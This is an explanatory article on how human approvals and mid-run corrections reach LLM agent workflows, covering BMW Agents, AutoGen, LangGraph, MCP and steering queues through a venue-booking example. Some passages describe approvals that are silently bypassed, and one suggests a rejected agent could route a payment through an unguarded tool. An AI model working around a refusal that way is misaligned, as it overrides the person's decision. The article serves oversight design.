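# How people give feedback to running LLM agents: requests through a human proxy and in-situ interventions

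## What are the two ways to give feedback to a running agent workflow?

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The program acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. Several agents that share a job form a workflow.

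People can give feedback to a running agent workflow in two ways. An agent can stop and ask a person something, or a person who is watching can send a correction that no agent asked for. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feedback given during a task from feedback given before or after it. Feedback before the task can prevent serious mistakes, but the person has to think of everything up front. Feedback during the task can still change the outcome, whereas feedback afterwards comes too late for that task.

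Suppose a workflow books a venue for a conference. One agent searches for venues, a second computes what each would cost, and a third pays the deposit on the chosen one. The organiser watches the run on her screen. Her original instruction gives the dates, the number of guests (150) and a budget limit of €30,000, but it doesn't mention that two speakers use wheelchairs.

### The loop and the context

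*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of the agent loop that later frameworks adopted. Each pass has a thought, an action and an observation. In the thought, the model writes out its reasoning, for instance that it should look for halls with at least 150 seats. In the action, it names a tool and the input for it. The program then runs the tool and returns the output to the model as text, which is the observation.

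The model's context is the record of all this so far. At step t, Yao and colleagues define it as

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the agent picks its next action on the basis of c_t. A thought counts as an action that touches nothing outside the model. It brings back no observation and only makes the context longer. *When to Intervene* (2026) has nearly the same formula, with the user's goal written separately from the trace of steps.

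Yao and colleagues found that prompting an agent to write down its thoughts helped it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent solved 71% of the games with their best prompt that included thoughts, against 45% with the best prompt that used actions alone. Written thoughts also let a person following the run read the agent's stated reasons for its actions, though these may not be its real reasons. This side effect matters more now than the scores, which are for a 2022 model.

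Newer agents run the same loop for longer. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, either requests a tool call or writes a closing message to the user. After a tool call, the program appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times in one turn. The simplest way for an agent to ask for something is to put a question in its closing message, since that message ends the turn and returns control to the user, as with any chatbot.

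The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. When the context nears that limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

The model's next action depends on its context, so a person's words can affect that action only after they are added to the context as text. A person can also intervene without sending the model a message, by killing the program or removing a tool. Evidence of that intervention then reaches the model in a later observation or not at all.

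### Planners, coordinators and teams

In *BMW Agents*, Crawford, Duffy and colleagues (2024) describe a framework for multi-agent workflows that they built at BMW's IT research centre. First, a planner agent splits the user's instruction into tasks and notes which task depends on which. For the conference, it would list finding venues, computing costs and paying the deposit, each dependent on the one before. A task queue holds the tasks and releases each when its turn comes. The coordinator, a part of the program, runs the planner, then the agents, then a verifier.

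The verifier is another agent that compares the final result with the original instruction, without having seen the plan, and returns true or false. If it returns false, the workflow goes back to planning. In the venue workflow, this check would run after the third agent has paid the deposit, so it is a poor substitute for a person who gives feedback earlier.

Agents that work together form a unit, and Crawford and colleagues list five ways to run one. The agents can each do their own tasks alone, take turns on one task in a fixed order, or pass it around as peers. A lead agent can also hand out pieces of the task, or broadcast one message to all the others and collect their replies. Where the order is open, on each pass of the loop an agent plans, then thinks about the task and which other agent could help. It then writes either @Self and takes an action, or the name of another agent, which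 goes next.

### Requests and in-situ interventions

To let a person take part in the workflow, Crawford and colleagues add a human proxy to the unit, a stand-in that agents can address by name as they address each other. Suppose the cost agent finds that a hall quotes its price without tax, and nothing in its context settles whether the €30,000 ceiling includes tax. It writes @HumanProxy with its question, and the program passes the question to the organiser. Crawford and colleagues call this "intentional" feedback, though "request" is a plainer name. Asking for approval of the deposit is also a request. The agent hands over to the proxy as it would to another agent, but the program may have to pause the unit because people take a while to reply.

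Their other category is "incidental" feedback, an in-situ intervention by a person who is monitoring the workflow and sees it drift from what they wanted. For example, the organiser notices that the venue agent has shortlisted a hall up two flights of stairs, and types that the venue must have step-free access. No agent asked for her message, so no stage of the loop is designed to receive it. Crawford and colleagues put it in the observation, the one place where outside text normally enters the loop, and the agent reads it on the next pass. Anthropic's software similarly represents both tool output and text that a person sends mid-run as "user" messages.

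Crawford and colleagues tested neither channel. Their paper reports no experiments, and its three example applications (a question-answering agent, an editor paired with a critic, and a software team of coder, architect and tester) don't use a human proxy. Their one argument for incidental feedback is that the loop tolerates irregular observations. If the program supplies only the word "Continue", the model carries on with the next stage. This is thin support, because it makes it plausible that an unexpected message won't derail the loop but leaves open whether the agent will do what the message asks. Later work provided evidence on that question. For example, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents by adding, revising or retracting instructions partway through their tasks.

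People gave feedback to running agents before BMW named the ways of doing it. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) had a language model plan a robot's actions. They fed it text about the results and treated a person's remarks as another kind of observation. The planner could ask a person about the scene or about preferences. A person could also change the goal mid-task, and when someone said "please stop", the planner produced the action "done", although nobody had prompted it to. These were demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues add that such behaviour varied in consistency.

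Yao and colleagues tried editing an agent's thoughts. In one failed ALFWorld run, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then solved the task. This is more invasive than an in-situ intervention because it rewrites the context instead of only adding to it. They showed a single example, which is little evidence of how often such edits would work.

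The two channels have since appeared together in GitLab's *Duo Workflow Human in the loop design*, a plan for coding agents on the company's software platform. In it, a "Response" is a person's reply to an agent's question, and a "Message" is general input that can alter the agent's course. Both channels also appear in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents. In one session, the agent stopped to confirm which way of working the user preferred and offered options. In another, the user asked for an update to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

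The README case shows a limit of requests. The agent has to start a request, so it has to notice a problem first. The model must write something like "I don't know whether the ceiling includes tax" at a point where it could just as easily assume an answer and move on. An agent that has misread the job doesn't know to ask. The venue agent is unlikely to ask about wheelchairs, since nothing in its context mentions them. When an agent does make a request, it stops until the organiser answers, so it can't act on a wrong guess while she thinks.

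The person initiates an intervention, so it depends on them noticing a problem. The organiser knows about the wheelchairs and can see the shortlist, but she may not read it among a few hundred tool calls. She probably won't open each hall's terms and conditions either, so she may not know that the deposit is non-refundable even if the agent has read it. The workflow also keeps running while she types. The venue agent may finish its search and the cost agent may start, and her message takes effect on the next pass at the earliest.

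Both methods can miss the same error. If a hall's website still shows last year's prices, the cost agent has no reason to ask, and the organiser sees a plausible total.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI oversight usually sort human involvement with another pair of terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop", which they use loosely. The loop here is the whole decision process, not the agent's cycle of thought, action and observation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the terms by cause and effect. It describes a person in the loop as a gate, because the process cannot produce its output without them. It describes a person on the loop as a switch, because the process produces its output by default but they can step in from outside to prevent, change or override it.

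A seemingly small difference in settings can determine which of the two applies. The organiser is a gate if the payment agent waits for her approval before paying the deposit, and a switch if the agent announces that it will pay in ten minutes unless she objects.

In-situ interventions fit the on-the-loop definition well, since the workflow runs without the organiser and she can change its course. For Baum and Laux, a person can affect a particular decision only if the correction can arrive before the output takes effect. The organiser's remark about stairs can affect the booking while the venue agent is still searching, but once the deposit has been paid, it can only affect what the workflow does next. If she watches the whole run and says nothing, she has no causal effect on the booking, but Baum and Laux do not consider her idle, since she would have stopped a bad one. Her role can also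 change during the run. In GitLab's design, a person can pause a workflow without being asked for input, and it then stays paused until a "Resume" event arrives, so a workflow that was running without her now has to wait.

Requests are harder to classify. An approval prompt puts the organiser in the loop if the software enforces it. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the developer can require approval before a tool runs, regardless of what the model decides. The kit also has a tool named AskUserQuestion, but the model decides whether to call it.

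An optional question like this fits neither definition. The organiser is not in the loop, because many runs could reach a paid deposit without any question. She is not quite on the loop either, because Baum and Laux require every default run to yield an output without her, and a run that has stopped to wait for her yields none. They do have a label for single outputs, which applies when the agent asked and her answer was necessary to that one result, even though the process in general can do without her. But a workflow does not have a human in the loop just because its agents can ask, since the agent decides in each run whether to do so.

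The classification also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route, which the driver can overrule. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, just as the organiser is in the loop for the payment and on the loop for the search. If the whole job is treated as one process, the organiser is in the loop for all of it, since no booking goes through without her approval, even if she never looked at a single hall.

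Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from overseeing because of cases like this. They define an overseer as someone with the preparation and position to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, which excludes a person who clicks "approve" every time without judgement. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, writing that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

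The organiser both approves the payment and watches the search. Baum and Laux expect this to cause some trouble, because approving keeps her engaged and familiar with the workflow but also makes her part of it, so she may lose the distance she needs to judge it. They suggest either a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation or an interface that confronts the person with disagreement. Here, the interface might show the going rate for similar halls next to the approve button. Only the interface is realistic for somebody booking one conference on her own.

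## How does an agent ask a person, and what happens while it waits?

The cost agent has to ask the organiser whether her €30,000 ceiling includes tax. Her answer decides whether the hall stays on the list, because it costs €27,000 before tax and €32,130 with 19% tax. In the BMW framework of Crawford and colleagues, the agent addresses the question to @HumanProxy, which ends its pass.

The matcher, a component that runs before every pass, then chooses who goes next. Developers can set it to work through a list in order, pick the agent that best fits the task, or look for a name after an @ sign. Here it finds the name and gives the human proxy the turn. The proxy passes the question to the organiser, who types "including tax". Her answer enters the cost agent's messages as text from outside the model, much as another agent's reply would, and the cost agent drops the hall.

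This makes requests easy to build, since an agent that can address other agents by name can address a person the same way. But nothing in its context distinguishes an agent that replies in seconds from a person who may take days, so it has little basis for judging whether a question is worth the delay.

Other agents don't automatically receive her answer. In this framework, each agent has a short memory of its own messages, which the program clears when the task ends. The payment agent receives the cost agent's result but not the conversation that produced it, so it learns that the ceiling includes tax only if the cost agent wrote that in its result.

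After handing over to a person, the program has to wait for an unknown length of time, and Crawford and colleagues don't describe how the pause works. Their software can resume a paused workflow, and it can restart one up to the last executed task from a record of completed tasks. That record leaves out half-finished tasks, so after a crash the cost agent would probably have to start its task again and repeat its question. Other frameworks specify what happens during the wait in more detail.

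### Holding the program open

The simplest program stops until the person answers. AutoGen, which began at Microsoft Research, is a framework for teams of agents, and its UserProxyAgent works this way. The developer adds it to the team, and when its turn comes, it runs a function that waits for the person's text, for instance at a command line or over an open connection to a web page. The team makes no progress until that function returns.

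Microsoft warns that this wait leaves the team in an "unstable state that cannot be saved or resumed", and recommends the proxy only for short exchanges, such as clicking a button for approval. If the server restarted while the organiser was at lunch, the question would be lost, along with any work the application hadn't saved before the agent asked it.

The type of team determines who decides to ask. In a round-robin team, agents take turns in a fixed order, so the person gets a turn every round whether or not any agent has a question. In Microsoft's example, one agent writes a four-line poem about the ocean, the proxy waits for a comment, and the run ends when the person types "APPROVE". Other teams have a selector, either a model with a prompt or a function the developer wrote, and the person gets a turn when the selector picks the proxy. In BMW's framework, the agent that has the question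 decides whether to ask.

### Ending the run

An application can let the team finish its run instead of waiting for the person's answer. It can save the team's state to storage and use the answer as the input to the next run. In AutoGen, a developer can set the run to end at a maximum number of turns or when an agent hands over to the user. A maximum of one turn returns control after every response, as in a chatbot.

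Microsoft demonstrates the hand-over with an agent that has no weather tool. A user asks it about the weather in New York, and it calls a tool named transfer_to_user, which ends the run. The user starts another run with the message "The weather in New York is sunny", and the agent continues with the earlier conversation still in its context.

The organiser can now take days to reply, because nothing is running in the meantime. But the application must save the state itself and remember which saved team her answer belongs to. A run also ends only between turns, so this method can't pause a tool halfway through, for example after it has looked up the deposit but before it pays.

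AutoGen is now in maintenance mode and, according to VentureBeat, gets fixes but no new features. Microsoft (2026) calls its Agent Framework the successor. With a single agent, the new framework still ends the run when a tool needs approval. The calling program then gets the user's answer and passes it back, in Microsoft's words, "as part of a new agent run".

Workflows with several steps use a separate mechanism. A step sends a request, the framework publishes it as an event, and the application shows it to the person. The framework then passes the answer and the original request to a separate function that the developer wrote. The step that asked doesn't run again, which matters for the payment problem below. The framework also saves a checkpoint after each round of steps, which includes unanswered requests, according to Microsoft. If the program crashes and restarts from the checkpoint,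 the framework publishes those requests again. Microsoft says the application can't supply an answer during the restart and has to wait until the request reappears.

In AutoGen, both the turn cap and the hand-over stop a team, but the developer has to write extra code to save the pending question. Microsoft overstates the limitation when it tells developers moving from AutoGen that AutoGen teams run continuously and have no built-in way to pause for human input.

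### Pausing at a checkpoint

LangGraph is a library from the company LangChain for building workflows as graphs. Each node is a function that does part of the work, such as searching for halls or paying a deposit. A developer can pause the workflow inside any node by calling the `interrupt` function.

The pause needs a checkpointer and a thread ID. The checkpointer is the component that writes the workflow's state to storage, and the thread ID is a label that tells it which saved state to load. LangChain describes the pause in enough detail to follow it step by step:

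1. The node calls interrupt and passes it the question. The function raises an exception, which is the signal programs normally use for errors, and the node breaks off at that line.
2. The exception passes up through the surrounding code until LangGraph's runtime, the part that runs the graph, catches it.
3. The runtime saves the state and returns the question to the application, which shows it to the organiser. The graph then waits indefinitely.
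4. When she answers, the application starts the graph again with the same thread ID and her answer, which LangGraph calls the resume value.
5. The runtime loads the checkpoint and runs the node again from its first line. This time interrupt returns her answer instead of raising an exception, and the node continues past it.

A checkpoint kept in the program's memory disappears when the program stops, so LangChain recommends storing checkpoints in a database for production use. The paused workflow also can't be resumed with the wrong thread ID. If the ID is new, LangGraph starts an empty thread.

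Because the pause is an exception, ordinary error handling can suppress it. Suppose a developer worried about failed payments puts the approval question inside a block that catches every error, logs it and moves on. The block also catches the pause, so the organiser never sees the question. If the payment comes next in the code, the deposit goes out without her approval. LangChain tells developers to keep `interrupt` out of such blocks.

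Other work can continue while an agent waits for a person. In BMW's framework, tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time, so a search for caterers could continue while the cost agent waits. By default, LangChain's ready-made approval component pauses after the model has written its tool calls and before any of them runs, so one payment that needs approval also delays a harmless search from the same turn. In the newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, only the payment waits. If several calls or agents are waiting at once, the application has to match each answer to the right question.

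### Paying the deposit twice

The restart in step 5 is the main pitfall. LangGraph repeats everything in the node that came before the question, because the exception discards the node's unfinished run and the checkpoint saves the workflow's data but not the line the function had reached.

This is harmless if those operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has the same result as doing them once. Marking a hall as "chosen" is idempotent, but paying €2,700 is not, because repeating the payment would send the money again.

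Suppose the organiser lets the payment agent pay deposits of up to €3,000 without approval. A developer writes one node that pays the deposit and then asks her about the seating:

```python
def book(state):
    pay_deposit(state["hall"], 2700)
    seating = interrupt("Rows or round tables?")
    return {"seating": seating}
```

The first run pays €2,700 and stops at the question. The organiser types "rows". LangGraph then reruns the node from the top, paying another €2,700 before returning her answer. A node with n questions after a payment pays n + 1 times, so answering a second question would trigger a third payment. The program reports no error, since each payment is valid on its own.

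The fix is to separate the question from the payment:

```python
def ask_seating(state):
    seating = interrupt("Rows or round tables?")
    return {"seating": seating}

def pay(state):
    pay_deposit(state["hall"], 2700, key="conference-deposit")
    return {"paid": True}
```

The node that restarts now contains only the question. The order of the two nodes doesn't matter here, because LangGraph resumes at the node that stopped and does not rerun finished ones.

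The key in the second version covers a different failure, in which the program might crash after the money has gone out but before the node finishes, and the next attempt would run the payment again. An idempotency key is a label sent with the payment so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and not charge again. LangChain's *Durable execution* guide recommends such keys. It also tells developers to wrap each operation that has outside effects in a "task". LangGraph stores a task's result and reuses it when it replays the node, so a task would have fixed the first version too, except after a crash in the middle of the payment.

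The restart also repeats calls to the language model, which can produce different text each time. For example, the model might write a question inside a node before the program pauses. The organiser reads "Is the hall in Bonn acceptable?" and answers yes. On the restart, the model writes "Is the hall in Cologne acceptable?", and LangGraph applies her yes to the new question because it matches answers to questions within a node by their order. Putting the model call in a task avoids this because the replay reuses the original question.

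### Checking prices again after a long wait

Stored results prevent double payments, but after a long wait they can be out of date. If the workflow looked up the hall's price on Friday and the organiser approves it on Tuesday, the program resumes with Friday's price. By then the price may have gone up, or somebody else may have booked the date.

LangChain advises reading facts such as prices, stock and policies again after a long pause and before the action that depends on them. The venue workflow should therefore always repeat the price check when it resumes, after the question and just before the payment. It should never repeat a payment.

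If the price has changed from €27,000 to €29,500, the organiser approved something that is no longer on offer, and the program should ask her again. The program also has to give the model the new price as a new observation, because the model's context still contains Friday's price.

Some companies approve payments in a separate system, so a payment may still be unapproved when someone resumes the workflow. LangChain suggests that one node submit the payment to that system and save the payment's reference number, and that a later node pause the workflow. Once resumed, the program looks up the payment's status. If approval is still pending, it pauses again instead of submitting a second payment.

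LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer unless the developer adds a time limit. Cloudflare, whose software also runs agent workflows, lets developers set a timeout. In its example, the program waits seven days and then either escalates the request or rejects it. If the request is to approve a deposit on a hall, rejecting it is the safer default, though the organiser may lose the hall.

### Closing the connection while the person thinks

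Agents often use tools that run on other companies' servers, and such a tool may itself need input from the person. For example, a booking site might require the organiser to confirm that she accepts a non-refundable deposit. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In MCP, the server provides the tools, the client is the program on the agent's side, and a request for user input is called an "elicitation".

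Until 2026 the server sent its question over a connection that stayed open, and it commonly kept the half-finished tool call in memory until the answer came. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains why this works on a laptop but breaks easily in a large company. A large service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them, so the organiser's answer had to reach the one copy that held her half-finished booking. Network equipment can also close a connection that stays quiet for too long, and a software update can shut down the copy holding her booking while she is still reading.

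The Model Context Protocol (2026) team replaced this arrangement with a pattern called multi round-trip requests in the version it released on 28 July 2026. When the agent calls the booking tool, the server replies that it needs input. The reply contains the question and usually a block of text called the request state, which holds whatever the server needs to resume the call later. This completes the exchange, and the connection can close. The client puts the question to the organiser, then sends the same call again with her answer and an exact copy of the request state. Any copy of the server can then continue the call.

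Supabase, a database company, had wanted to use elicitations for some time, but its MCP server keeps nothing in memory between calls. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said the change will let its tools ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to confirm a query that would delete data.

The new version also lets a server ask a question only while it is handling a call from the client, a restriction that earlier versions only recommended. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team wrote before the release that every question would therefore trace back to something the user or the user's agent started. The organiser may still not know which of her agent's calls led to the question.

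The request state passes through the client, so a malicious client could alter it, for example to switch an approval from one hall to another. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the state as if it came from an attacker. If the state affects what the server does, the server must protect it, for instance with a cryptographic signature, and reject any altered copy. The rules also recommend including the user's identity, the original request and a short expiry time in the signed text.

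None of this limits an approval to one use. If the server's final reply gets lost and the client sends the approved call again, the second copy also has a valid signature, so the server will take the deposit twice unless it keeps its own record of the approvals it has used. LangGraph's restart problem can also return. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* guide, the MCP software for the Ruby programming language has a mode for older clients that runs the tool's code again with the answers attached, for up to eight rounds. A tool that pays before it asks would then pay twice.

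Caldeira built a demonstration that combines the MCP pattern with LangGraph. An agent tries to run a script that would delete a table of users from a production database. The server replies with a form where the operator must confirm the deletion and name the environment. The agent then pauses with `interrupt` in a node that does nothing else, and another node repeats the call with the operator's answers. The deletion is simulated. The demonstration uses only one server, so it doesn't show another copy taking over, but nothing in the design appears to prevent that.

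The demonstration saves state in two places. The agent's checkpoint lets the workflow resume where it stopped. The server protects the database by checking the request state, so a client can't forge an approval for another script. Caldeira's request state expires after five minutes, which limits how long anyone could misuse a stolen copy. If an operator approves the deletion after that, the server refuses it and the agent has to start the call over.

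### What the person can answer

In BMW's framework the person replies in free text. Many requests are about one specific tool call, however, and there the program needs to know exactly what to do with it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes four answers that a developer can allow for each tool. Here they are for a call that would pay a €2,700 deposit:

| Answer | What the program does | What the model reads |
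|---|---|---|
| Approve | Makes the payment as the model wrote it | The payment tool's normal result |
| Edit | Makes the payment with the organiser's changes, such as a lower amount | A note that a person replaced the call, then the tool's result |
| Reject | Skips the payment | An error message that the user rejected the call, with her reason if she gave one |
| Respond | Skips the payment | Her text, as a successful result of the tool |

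A refusal looks to the model like a failed tool call. If the organiser gives no reason, the program tells the model, in a standard text, that the tool did not run and that it shouldn't try the same call again unless the user asks.

That text covers only the same call, so an agent that reads "rejected: too expensive" might still offer the venue a smaller deposit or use a bank-transfer tool for which the developer forgot to require approval. LangChain recommends stating in a refusal whether the agent should give up the action, ask a question or try a safer alternative. In AG2, another agent framework, if the developer has set up no way to reach a person, the agent's turn normally ends without running the tool, and the model gets no error message that it could try to work around.

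"Respond" is for tools whose only purpose is to ask the person something, such as the question about tax. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. If the organiser types "No, find somewhere cheaper" as a response to the payment call, the model receives those words as the result of a successful payment. It might interpret this correctly, or it might report that it has paid the deposit. Newer versions of LangChain mark both responses and refusals as human decisions so that the user interface can distinguish them from real tool output.

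An edit can also confuse the model, because the model's own message still shows a payment of €2,700 but the result is for €2,000. Without an explanation, it might treat this as a mistake and pay again. The note therefore makes clear that a person changed the call on purpose, and it ends with what ran instead. LangChain still advises small changes, because after a large one the model may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times.

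An invalid answer can also cause double payments. In LangChain's newer mode, if the organiser answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the other requests can run while those requests still appear to be waiting. If she answers them again, the tools run twice. LangChain recommends checking the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

A tool can even run after a person has rejected the call. A developer can write a rule that decides which calls need approval, such as deposits above €2,500. LangChain's component applies this rule again when the workflow resumes, and if the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs regardless of the person's answer. Suppose the hall is in Zurich and the rule converts Swiss francs to euros at the current exchange rate. The deposit comes to €2,510, so the agent asks the organiser for approval.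 Overnight the franc falls, which lowers the deposit to €2,490. The organiser rejects it in the morning, but the agent pays it.

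## How does an unrequested correction reach a running agent?

While the venue agent is fetching another hall's web page, the organiser objects to the hall up the stairs by typing "The venue must have step-free access". The program now has to add her sentence to the agent's context.

In the BMW framework, Crawford and colleagues deliver an unrequested correction as an observation, which the loop can handle even when it is unexpected. Observations are the only input that can be added from outside while the loop runs, because the system message and the user's instruction come before the loop starts and the model writes the thoughts and actions itself.

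This leaves a gap at the end of the run. When an agent has its final result, it writes an agreed closing phrase instead of an action. The program leaves the loop when it finds that phrase, so no observation follows. If her sentence arrives while the model is writing its last message, the program needs another place to put it, and Crawford and colleagues don't describe one.

BMW's agents also write their tool calls as ordinary text, so any text can follow them. Many newer interfaces treat a tool call as structured data that needs a matching result. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a request fails if the program puts a system message between a call and its result. Agent products in 2026 therefore tend to put a person's message directly after the tool results instead of inside them. The model still reads the message at the same moment, in the first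 model call after a step boundary, the point between the end of the running tool calls and the next model call.

### Steering the turn in progress

A turn is one user request and all the work the agent does for it. When a program adds a new message to a turn that is still running, developers call this steering.

GitHub offers steering in its Copilot SDK, a kit for building applications on its coding assistant. The application sends the message in "immediate" mode, and the SDK adds it to the conversation as a new user message before the next call to the model. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the message takes effect after that call. If the turn ends first, the SDK moves the message to the front of the ordinary queue, where it starts the next turn. This fallback closes the gap in the BMW design, but the organiser's remark then reaches the agent only after it has delivered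 its shortlist.

GitHub recommends steering when an agent is about to make a mistake, and its example message begins "Actually, don't create that file". This works only if the message arrives before the model calls the tool that creates the file. Otherwise, the agent reads the message after the file has been created and can at best delete it. GitHub calls steering "best-effort".

Codex has a similar command, `turn/steer`, which adds the user's text to the running turn without starting a new one, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. A separate command, `turn/interrupt`, cancels the turn.

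### Skipping calls that have not started

A model often includes several tool calls in one message. Suppose the venue agent's message contains four, which fetch the web pages of three halls and then email an enquiry to the hall up the stairs. The organiser's message arrives while the second page is loading.

OpenClaw, an agent program that people can message through chat apps such as Telegram and Discord, changed how it handles this case during 2026. According to the June version of its *Steering queue*, OpenClaw ran all four calls before looking for new messages, so the enquiry went out. The later version describes a check between calls that run one after another. With that check, OpenClaw finds her message after the second page loads and skips the other two calls, so the hall never gets the enquiry.

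The two skipped calls still need results, because the model's message contains four requests. OpenClaw gives each skipped call a substitute result, "Skipped to process an incoming message." The model reads two real results, two substitutes and then the organiser's sentence. Without the substitutes, it might continue as if the enquiry had been sent. OpenClaw also delivers reports from other agents at this point, so the incoming message may not come from a person.

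The check doesn't cover two kinds of call. OpenClaw launches the first call in an agent's message without looking for new messages, to avoid discarding a plan before any of it has run. It also never skips parallel calls, because it launches them together. If the four calls had run in parallel, the enquiry would have gone out however quickly the organiser typed.

This is a reasonable choice for searches, where the worst outcome is an unneeded page. It is worse for payments. If the model's message contains a single call that pays the deposit, a correction that arrives before the payment starts won't prevent it. Only an approval prompt on the payment tool reliably lets the organiser approve or stop the payment at that point.

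OpenClaw also shows a "Send now" link below a waiting message. Clicking it interrupts the running tools that can safely stop, but doesn't end the run. The model then reads the message along with a note that the user interrupted those tools. This is partly a form of cancellation, which has its own problems.

### Steering or queueing

The alternative to steering is queueing, where the program holds the message until the turn ends. This works well for a request for more work, such as "Also find a caterer", because the venue agent can finish its search first. But a queued correction can arrive too late. The organiser's sentence about step-free access would reach the agent after it had chosen a hall, and after it had paid the deposit if the same turn included the payment.

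Products differ in whether they queue or steer by default. GitHub's SDK queues a message unless the developer chooses otherwise, because queueing is predictable and can't disrupt work in progress. GitHub adds that several steering messages in quick succession can lower the quality of a turn and that long ones may confuse the agent. Replit's software-building agent steers by default and lets users switch to queueing. OpenClaw also steers by default.

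Amp, another coding agent, used to queue messages and now steers. It switched, according to Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue*, so that the agent acts on feedback sooner and skips unnecessary verification, presumably including tests of code that the user has already asked it to change. Users who find the new behaviour too abrupt can begin a message with "When done, then" instead of "Now". Some built-in actions, such as shipping the finished code, still queue.

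None of these companies published measurements, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Steering a message that could have waited may make the agent lose track of its task, while queuing an urgent one may let it finish the wrong job. Steering is the better default when a turn includes irreversible actions, because people tend to leave defaults alone and won't always think about delivery while typing an objection.

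Queueing has less obvious drawbacks too. In GitHub's SDK, each queued message starts its own full turn. If the organiser queues "step-free access" and then "within walking distance of the station", the agent searches once for halls that meet the first condition and again for halls that meet both. OpenClaw's "collect" mode merges compatible queued messages into one turn. Replit's agent works through its queue automatically only while somebody has the project editor open, so a message queued just before the organiser closes her laptop may wait until she opens it again.

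### Accepted but not yet read

The organiser's screen can show her message as sent long before the model reads it. OpenClaw acknowledges a message once it has saved it, without waiting for the running agent to accept it. The program then has to pass the message to the running turn and add it to the context, and the model reads it only on its next call. Codex answers a steering message with the ID of the turn that accepted it, but this doesn't confirm that the model has read the message.

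If a call to the model fails while a steering message is waiting, OpenClaw retries the original request first and then gives the waiting message its own turn. The organiser's correction then becomes a queued message, even though she didn't choose that.

Sometimes the program can't tell whether the agent has read a message. OpenClaw's *Codex queue steering and feedback upload* covers this case for when OpenClaw uses Codex as its engine. If OpenClaw has sent Codex a message but has no confirmation that Codex read it, OpenClaw doesn't send it again, because the first copy may still arrive. An agent that reads "order 20 more chairs" twice might order 40. The drawback is that a lost correction stays lost until the organiser notices.

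An acknowledgement therefore means that the program has her message. She has to look at the agent's next few steps to see whether the message had any effect. If the agent then searches for halls with lifts, the message got through. If it emails the hall up the stairs, she can't tell from that alone whether the model ignored her or hasn't read her message yet.

### How long the correction takes

Let a step run from one step boundary to the next, so that it contains one model call and the tool calls that the model asked for. The delay between the moment the agent goes wrong and the first action that the organiser's message can affect has four parts:

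$$D = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{write}} + R + T_{\text{model}}$$

The user has to notice the problem and write a message. The message then waits for R, the time left in the running step. The model then takes one call to read the message and write its next action.

The organiser can shorten the first two parts by watching closely and typing little. R depends on the agent, and it is usually longer than people would guess. Suppose steps have varying lengths S and her message arrives at a random moment. Long steps fill more of the run than short ones, so her message is more likely to arrive during a long step. If p(s) is the share of steps with length s, the chance that it arrives during a step of that length is s·p(s)/E[S], where E[S] is the mean step length. On average it arrives halfway through, which leaves s/2. Adding up over all lengths gives the mean time left:

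$$E[R] = \sum_s \frac{s\,p(s)}{E[S]}\cdot\frac{s}{2} = \frac{E[S^2]}{2\,E[S]}$$

In an illustrative run of ten steps, nine take 10 seconds each and one takes 310 seconds because the agent is waiting for a slow booking site. If a message is equally likely to arrive at any moment and must wait for the current step to end, its average wait is the mean of S² divided by twice the mean of S, where S is the step length. The mean of S is 40 seconds and the mean of S² is (9 × 100 + 96,100)/10 = 9,700, so the average wait is 9,700/(2 × 40), or about 121 seconds. This is longer than half the mean step, which is 20 seconds, because the long step fills 310 of the run's 400 seconds and about three messages in four arrive during it.

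Waits also vary widely around the mean. In this run, a quarter of messages wait ten seconds or less, and almost half wait more than two minutes. If the organiser takes 60 seconds to notice the problem and 20 seconds to write, and a model call takes 5 seconds, the total averages about 206 seconds. More than half of that is R, so typing faster would barely help her.

People react to what they see, so real corrections don't arrive at random moments. Suppose the agent announces the slow booking step and the organiser objects. She takes 80 seconds to notice and write her message, which then waits another 230 seconds. If she objects to a search result instead, the wait depends on what the agent is running 80 seconds later.

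The length of a step also depends on the product. Suppose the agent requests four tool calls that take 30 seconds each and run one after another. If the program checks for messages only after the whole batch, as OpenClaw did in June, a message that arrives during the batch waits 60 seconds on average. If it checks after each call, the average wait is 15 seconds. Running the four calls in parallel would take 30 seconds and also give an average wait of 15 seconds, but all four would have taken effect before the program checked for messages.

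Long steps cause most of the delay, so the best remedy is to split them. OpenClaw does this for some shell commands. If one of its code-running tools is only waiting for commands to finish, the tool can stop waiting so that the agent receives a message. The commands continue in the background, and the agent collects their output later. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example checked on the booking site every 30 seconds. The 310-second step would become ten steps of 30 seconds and one of 10, and a message's mean wait would fall from 121 seconds to 12.5. This would take ten more model calls, and the 12.5-second figure doesn't include their time.

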